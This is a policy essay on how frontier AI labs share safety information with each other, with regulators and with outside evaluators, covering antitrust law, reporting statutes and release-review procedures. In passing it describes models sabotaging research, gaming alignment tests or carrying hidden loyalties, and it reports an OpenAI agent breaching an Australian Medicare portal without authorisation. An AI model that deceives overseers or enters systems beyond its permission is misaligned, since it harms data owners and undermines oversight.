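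Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analysed the same problem for ordinary computer security in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, firms that share information can each reach a given level of security at lower cost, so they all spend less on it. For example, if two firms each spend 10 and half of each firm's findings are useful to the other, sharing gives each the equivalent of spending 15. If both then cut their spending to 7, each has the equivalent of 10.5 and is slightly more secure than before they shared. If they cut it to 6, each has the equivalent of 9 and is less secure. This resembles risk compensation, except that the firms use the benefit to save money. Gordon and colleagues also found that without an additional incentive, each firm will try to use the others' information and withhold its own.

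In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged each sector of American industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre for security information. Banks opened theirs the following year. Such exchanges can be one-sided. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 companies and other non-federal organisations were receiving threat data through a related government programme, the Department of Homeland Security's automated system, but only six were sharing any in return. Some of the rest may have had little to offer, and receiving data automatically is much easier than preparing it to share.

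Six large AI labs should notice a silent member more easily than 190 organisations would. They also have a stronger reason to help one another, because a disaster at one lab could bring regulation for all of them. If preventing this shared harm made a report worth more than 3 units to the lab that sent it, the problem in the example would disappear. But AI labs sell very similar products, so a helpful report is more likely to strengthen a direct competitor than it would be in an exchange between a bank and a power company.

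Removing names from reports would spare labs embarrassment, but would also make it harder to see which labs never contribute. An intermediary could solve this by hiding the names from other labs while counting each lab's contributions. It could then require a minimum number of reports, though labs might submit trivial ones. Random audits would be harder to satisfy with trivial reports, because an auditor could look for serious findings that a lab had failed to share.

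Members may also withhold findings because they fear what officials would do with a report. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding triggers a legal duty to report it to the government. That may be true, but keeping these exchanges confidential could also prevent officials from learning about a danger that six companies already know of.

The Trump administration proposed a government-led information-sharing centre for AI in July 2025. FDD reported that in February 2026 an official at the American cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for creating it. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new ones. His organisation runs one of those channels, so he is not a neutral judge, but a new centre would need time to earn the labs' trust.

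### What competitors may lawfully tell each other

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Felstead identifies four concerns about cooperation between AI labs: the labs might restrict output, fix prices, divide the market or exchange competitively sensitive information. Courts usually condemn price-fixing and similar agreements without considering whether they had any benefits. But they judge most exchanges of information by their likely effects, so the legal risk depends on what the labs tell one another. The ratings below are judgements based on these distinctions, not court rulings.

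| Exchange or agreement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or signs of a cyberattack | Low | Technical information that helps each lab protect its own product |
| A method for testing models | Low | Reveals little about prices or plans |
| Customer records used to trace distillation | Moderate | May reveal who buys what, and at what price |
| A dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Moderate | May reveal future products |
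| Prices, release dates or plans for computing power | High | Lets competitors coordinate |
| A joint promise to pause development | High | Restricts output |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. FDD explains that they made an exception for information that might reveal important business details or affect prices. The exception matters most for distillation, where the evidence is largely what customers did. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Bloomberg's report that the labs were unsure what they could lawfully share about distillation and would cooperate more if the rules were clearer.

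In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that labs need an intermediary, either the government or a private body, because sharing information directly risks breaking antitrust law. An intermediary can remove sensitive details before passing a report on, but using one does not make an exchange lawful. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold reports back to them. The department alleged that processors had used the reports to raise prices and cut output.

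A good purpose does not make an agreement to limit competition lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would have similar difficulty defending their agreement.

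Four subscribers have already brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They sued in California on 18 September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported him the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to the companies agreeing to do so. The outcome may depend on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. The case does not directly concern the exchange of jailbreaks, but it could make lawyers more cautious about any meeting between labs.

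Labs currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on the subject, according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). The agencies told companies to consult the statutes and case law instead. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new guidance, and the Justice Department acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area.

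Felstead proposes both new guidance from the agencies and legislation modelled on existing laws about information sharing and joint research. One such law already limits the damages that companies face over joint research if they notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement. In its comments to the agencies, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours (clear exemptions) for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, state attorneys general, who can also bring antitrust cases, rejected fixed exemptions for information sharing and asked the agencies to assess each exchange as a whole.

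The two positions are easier to reconcile for some kinds of information than for others. A safe harbour for sharing jailbreaks and signs of attack would pose little danger to consumers, but one that covered anything companies describe as safety could extend to release dates, since a lab can always say it delayed a model to make it safer.

Federal officials have been unsympathetic to the labs' request for a broad antitrust exemption. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption to start work (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Three days after the essay, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions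 (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the labs had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as digging a moat against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Altman's reply is persuasive for narrow exchanges. The Forum's members have shared vulnerabilities since 2025 under procedures they designed to comply with antitrust law. Legal uncertainty is therefore a weak reason to keep a dangerous jailbreak from a competitor, though it does justify caution about a joint pause.

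### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an organisation with a wider role than the Forum. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American-led body to test frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two companies.

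Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards before it became more involved. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by 24 September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

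The authority has four planned tasks: supporting outside tests of models before release, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, defining how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought the government's testing centre, CAISI, lacked the resources to do enough, but a second tester might duplicate its work.

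Common rules and accredited auditors could help with members that don't report incidents. Under the Forum's voluntary agreement, a lab that reports nothing has broken no promise. If the authority defined which incidents a lab must report, an auditor could compare the lab's internal records with its reports and find what it had left out. In the six-lab example, an audit that found hidden jailbreaks in one quarter out of five would be enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

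The authority would need a way to punish a lab that failed an audit, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because the law requires most of them to belong, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI lab could leave a voluntary authority, and would be most tempted to do so when the rules delayed or blocked an important release.

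Critics outside the three companies object that the authority would let market leaders write rules for their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. The reported plan gives his objection some support. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would not be part of the first round of assessments, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

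Even neutral rules can favour large companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The authority could avoid this by applying its rules only to models above a high capability threshold, which few small companies can afford to train. That would not help developers of open-weight models if the standards required safeguards that a company can maintain only on its own servers. Such a rule might be justified for a model that can build cyberattacks, but it would also remove the leading labs' cheapest competitors.

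In their argument about racing, Wasil and colleagues count having fewer competitors as an advantage, as long as the leaders are careful. Gomez's complaint is largely about the same effect. The disagreement is over whether to trust the leaders with less competition, and the labs' poor grades for preparing against existential risk are a reason to involve outsiders. Smaller developers and independent researchers could help write the standards, and the authority could publish them with the reasons for each. Government approval of the rules, as with FINRA, would be a stronger protection. It might also reduce the antitrust risk, because competitors are legally safer following rules that an agency has approved and supervises than making their own.

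## Disclosure to governments, outside evaluators and the public

Confidential exchange between labs leaves out governments, independent researchers and the public. These groups would bear most of the harm from a disaster, but they learn only what labs choose or are legally required to tell them, so they cannot correct mistakes that labs do not disclose.

### The case against secret development

Labs use new models themselves before they sell them. A model may write code, run experiments and help train its successor while outsiders still see only the previous generation. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that testing models before public deployment doesn't manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before they are released. For instance, a model could sabotage the lab's research, or a thief could copy its weights.

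*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the safety group Apollo Research, describes two ways a lab's secret internal use of AI could cause harm. In one, the lab hands much of its research to a model whose goals differ from its developers', and the work moves too fast for staff to notice the difference. In the other, the model does what the lab wants, and the lab uses it to gain economic or political power before any government realises what the lab has.

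Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize a country. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. A group with AI systems that could do the same work would need fewer people to agree. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about exclusive access to the strongest systems and about systems with hidden loyalties. Secrecy makes both more likely, because outsiders cannot request access to a model or inspect it if they do not know it exists.

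This is an argument for telling outsiders what a lab's models can do, who may use them and under what rules. It does not require the lab to publish weights or training methods. It is also an argument against telling only one government, because that government's leaders could abuse an exclusive capability too.

Outsiders have already found problems that labs missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also found some in a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it published in October. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The labs had agreed to give METR access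 in all three cases, so these cases are weak evidence about what a lab would do if it had something serious to hide.

The labs' main reply is that they can show trusted evaluators information they withhold from the public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it should be accountable for its decisions, but states that some relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he also supports giving evaluators employee-like access.

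Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that private evaluation is enough (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against agreed rules. A model may also do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. If a few evaluators weigh the evidence in private, even honest and skilled ones, other researchers cannot criticise their methods or build standards from them.

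### What overseers need and what rivals could use

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing information about how dangerous a system is, which overseers mostly need, more widely than information about how to build it, which rivals mostly want. Only governments would learn about training runs, data, computing power and planned uses. Test results, incident reports, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own.

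Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a method for aligning a model may also make it more capable. The table below gives a rough judgement of the overlap for the kinds of information that matter most when a lab uses AI to speed up its own research.

| Information | Use to an overseer | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | Shows which safeguards failed and who needs a warning | Small |
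| Scores of unreleased models, and when staff began using them | Shows how far the lab is ahead of its public products | Shows how close the race is, but not how to catch up |
| Forecasts for the next model | Gives time to prepare | Helps it plan its own releases |
| What limits the lab's progress | Shows whether progress could speed up further, and how to slow it | Shows which problems to solve first |
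| Training methods | Small, if it can test the model | Large |

Publishing incident reports and keeping training methods secret would satisfy most overseers without hurting the lab much. It is harder to decide whether to disclose scores and forecasts, because they can affect how hard rivals race. The hardest decision is whether to disclose what limits progress. A government that wanted to slow AI research would need to know whether chips, data or staff were limiting it, but a competitor could use the same information to decide what to buy.

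### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of its deepest look inside a lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR also saw data on training, computing power and headcount, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside companies.

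METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the METR team held this view.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks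 less than its competitors do.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they estimated on average that their best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Overall progress may also speed up less than individual work, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

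Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

### What Anthropic redacted

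According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

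That reason is plausible for algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, though, as with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's training, it also fits the company's commercial interest.

Readers can still check part of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores for public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. The scores METR published for unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. Readers can also see how much the result changes under different assumptions. They cannot test the unreleased models, or check how much of the acceleration came from AI or whether there were bottlenecks. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration, anywhere from slight to nearly threefold, and anyone who believes the narrower claim of a doubling is relying on METR's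 judgement.

METR gave readers some grounds for that trust. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

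The terms of access have improved. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of one report. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether a finding depended on the missing material. This allows readers to at least discount conclusions that rest on redacted information.

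Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. The argument for secrecy relies on careful leading labs using their lead for safety, and this check would have provided some of the best evidence yet on whether one of them does. Disclosing the overall split would have revealed little about how to train a model.

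### The public and private versions of a report

The clearest benefit of METR's access came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted the possibility that the speedup exceeded twofold, which a policymaker would most have wanted to know about.

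In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

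METR's correction came nearly four months after the date of those models. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its old rate, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. Oversight that relies on occasional reports falls further behind as research accelerates, even if the reports take no longer to write.

### A parliamentary request

In November, Liam Byrne, the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated that the information could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

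Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this did not rule out giving it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that Anthropic's reason applies to competitors and not to a committee of Parliament. The remaining objection is that the committee might leak the report. If 20 members and staff read it, and each had the 0.5% chance of leaking it that Wasil and colleagues imagine, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Sharing information with METR also carries some risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

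Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the security to protect information, the expertise to understand it, the power to act on it, and independence. A parliamentary committee is independent but has few technical staff. The British government's AI Security Institute has the expertise and already works with Anthropic, so it could read the full report and advise the committee on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's consent.

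### Reporting to authorities

Reporting laws let officials get some information without negotiating for it each time. Kolt and colleagues write that companies might resist these laws because a report can reveal trade secrets, damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and because no company wants to be the only one reporting. A duty to disclose test results could also lead some developers to test less.

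Some proposals aim to overcome obstacles to incident reporting by AI companies. An incident report can describe the dangerous use without describing the model's architecture or training. Officials can remove a company's name before passing its report to other developers, though readers may guess it from the details. Companies can pay a deposit that they get back as they report in good faith. Governments can protect companies from liability for what they report, and can penalise false or incomplete reports.

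California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopts several of these ideas. Large developers must publish a safety framework and periodically send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This directly addresses the worry about secret internal use, but the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment. Anthropic's August report shows how much such a summary can leave out. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

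New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act.

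| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; the state publishes anonymised summaries |
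| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | State officials | Companies may redact sensitive details from published frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None needed for the audit, which is annual | From 2028 | Independent auditor | The auditor can examine records that the public does not see |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |

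New York's deadline for reporting incidents is a fifth as long as California's, which matters when an attack is still under way. But a deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition, and most of California's definition requires someone to have been hurt. The clause on deception has no such requirement, though it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. This exclusion gives labs one less reason to avoid difficult tests, but it also means they need not report a worrying result from such a test to the state as an incident.

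Auditors can catch what a company fails to report, but Cotra's objection applies here too. They can check whether a lab followed its own safety framework much more easily than they can judge whether the framework is good enough.

### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, so that officials can examine the models directly rather than rely on companies' descriptions.

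The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but the government can pressure labs in other ways. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release information about how the framework works.

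Thirty days may be enough to find that a model can build cyberattacks, and early access lets officials warn defenders. But a lab can use a model internally for months without triggering the review, and the prospect of a delayed release gives it some reason to do so. Secrecy about the framework also prevents the public from knowing whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous, for political reasons or by mistake. Officials may gain early knowledge of powerful capabilities that outsiders cannot examine.

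### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

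California's law would probably not have required a report. Nobody appears to have been injured, and minor effects are far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's 72-hour deadline was not yet in force, and it would have made no difference because the state's law uses a similar definition. An Illinois auditor might have found the breach in OpenAI's records, but perhaps not until a year later.

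The European code comes closer to requiring a report, because a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Whether this attack was serious enough is debatable, and the report would have gone to the EU, not the Australian government. US officials' access to models before release would not have helped either, since it lets them test a model but gives them no right to be told what it does after release. Australia's privacy law makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, but that organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

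Kolt and colleagues' proposal fits the case better than any of these laws. Its reportable incidents include a system entering a network without authorisation or illegally accessing private data, and it covers near misses that harmed nobody. A lower threshold would bring officials many more reports, most of them trivial, and require staff to sort them. But officials can learn from an agent entering a government system without permission even when it does little damage, because a more capable agent could do the same elsewhere.

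The laws also don't require labs to tell the victim. A lab may need a few days to work out what its agent did, but the system's owner can start checking records and fixing the vulnerability as soon as the lab notifies them. Software researchers already notify owners privately for this reason. OpenAI could have told the Australian government which portal its agent had entered, when, and what it had done there, without revealing anything that would help a competitor train a model.

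## How a lab decides what to release

To warn the owner of a breached system within days, a lab needs someone on staff whose job is to decide what to disclose. Wasil and colleagues propose three procedures for such decisions: a review board, a questionnaire, and a form of delayed publication they call responsive release. They concede that a lab could game all three, so the procedures mainly help a lab that already wants to avoid a catastrophe.

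Suppose a lab's researchers find a way to skip calculations that barely affect a model's output. This cuts the cost of training the lab's next model from $200 million to $100 million. It also cuts the cost of a safety test, which runs a model millions of times to look for signs of sabotage, from $1 million to $100,000. The researchers want to publish everything in one paper.

### The review board

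The board would include at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams, and could consult outsiders. Members would first skim a paper to decide whether it needed a full review. They would then have a fixed time, such as two weeks, to recommend publishing it, withholding it, or publishing it with parts removed. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten decisions to need full review at the rate labs were publishing in 2023. Labs that now use AI to do research may have many more.

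In the example, the safety member would want other labs to have the cheaper test. The governance member would worry that news of the saving might intensify the race. The security member would ask how many people already know the method, since each of them could leak it. The board would probably recommend splitting the paper, which is easier if the researchers consult the board before they start, because they can then write separate programs for training and testing.

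Board members work for the company they are supposed to restrain. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a member who opposes a release might fear retaliation, and they let each lab decide whether the board's recommendations are binding. A lab could give an outside auditor a list of the times its leaders overruled the board. A board chosen for its caution could also block papers that should be released, since it has nobody to speak for the outside researchers who would use them.

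### The questionnaire

Before a major release, the researchers would answer ten questions in writing, and the lab's leaders would read the answers. For one question, the researchers would imagine that the release had led to a catastrophe, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and explain what might have happened. If any explanation is at least somewhat plausible, they should consider another way to release the work.

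A lab can also ask whether it would feel pressure to move faster if another group had released the work first. The researchers in the example would, so they should expect rivals to react the same way. They must also consider what would happen if every lab released similar work, and how much careless developers would benefit. A company with $100 million could now train a model that used to cost $200 million.

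The researchers then consider whether partial disclosure would bring the same benefits. Here that depends on whether others can run the cheap test without learning how to train cheaply. If the testing program does not reveal the training method, the lab can distribute the program. If it does, the lab could lend the program to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator could test other companies' models.

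Reviews of medical research have found that checklists can improve the detection of safety risks and reduce fatal complications. This is only weak evidence for the questionnaire, because surgical checklists are mostly used to confirm definite tasks, such as counting the sponges, while the questionnaire requires researchers to judge a paper's effect on an industry. Wasil and colleagues also warn that researchers might treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

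### Responsive release

Under responsive release, the researchers write their paper, time-stamp it and store it in an encrypted private archive with a short statement of why they withheld it. The lab publishes the paper when another team publishes something sufficiently similar, and may also publish it after a set period. The researchers can then prove they made the discovery first, so they have less reason to rush to publish.

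The English scientist Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", his law of how springs stretch. (Wasil and colleagues give the Latin as *ut pondus sic tensio*, which contains a *p* and a *d* that the anagram lacks.)

A cryptographic hash, like those Anthropic publishes for the software flaws it finds, does the same job more securely. A common hash function, SHA-256, always produces a code of 64 characters. The lab would use it as follows:

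1. It adds a long random number to the paper and computes the hash of the two together.
2. It publishes the hash, which fixes the date.
3. When it later releases the paper and the random number, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

Changing one comma in the paper would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The random number prevents a rival from computing the hash of a likely sentence and checking whether it matches. Hooke's anagram was weaker on both counts, because a modern computer could list all of the about 1.2 billion arrangements of its 14 letters, and more than one of them might make sense.

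A matching hash does not show that the finding is correct. A lab could also publish hashes of 100 guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

Some mathematicians are considering hashes because AI has made it easier for two people to find the same result. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted someone who had suggested that a friend with an AI-generated proof post a hash of it. The friend was losing sleep worrying that someone else would ask an AI the same question. Hall had reported in July, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, that this had already happened in cryptography. A doctoral student at MIT and two University of California cryptographers had used the same OpenAI model in different ways on the same problem.

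If rivals rediscover findings sooner, labs will have to decide more often what counts as "sufficiently similar". Suppose a rival publishes a method that cuts training costs by 30%. If the lab then publishes its own method, which cuts the original costs by 50%, it lowers everyone's costs by a further 29%. The lab should therefore ask whether the two papers cover the same subject and how much its own would add to what is already public.

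Responsive release also works less well if every lab adopts it, because each then waits for another to publish first. Five labs could have the same method while each believed it was ahead. The hashes of their papers would not reveal the overlap, since two papers about the same method have different hashes. A trusted custodian could read all the papers and tell the labs about the overlap, but an archive of every lab's secrets would attract spies.

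Delay does the most harm when the findings are about safety, so Wasil and colleagues would let researchers appeal for an exemption. The researchers in the example would have a good case for releasing the test. If five other labs each ran it ten times a year, the cheap version would save them $45 million, or let them test far more often for the same money.

Together, the three procedures might lead to a plan like this:

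| Part of the finding | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the full paper | Everyone | Immediately |
| What the safety test measures, and how the lab's own models did | Everyone | After the board's two-week review |
| Program that runs the test cheaply | Independent evaluators; other labs too, if it does not reveal the training method | Within two months |
| The fact that training costs have halved | Government testing centre, in confidence | Before the lab trains its next model |
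| Training method | Named staff | Until another team publishes something close to it; the board reconsiders after a year |

The lab's own behaviour could still make the plan fail. If the lab suddenly halved its prices, rivals would suspect that its costs had fallen and start looking for the reason.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

Biologists have tried this kind of review on dangerous research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel the US government set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks, reviewed both papers. That December it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments.

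In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the moratorium, which lasted until January 2013. In February experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication in full, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March the American board reconsidered the papers, which had been revised, and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both came out, with their methods, by the end of June. This was before the moratorium ended, although Wasil and colleagues place publication after it.

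The review therefore delayed the papers by some months but did not keep the methods secret. Wasil and colleagues credit the board and the moratorium with giving governments and researchers time to write new safety standards. The pause in experiments contributed at least as much to that benefit as the delay in publishing.

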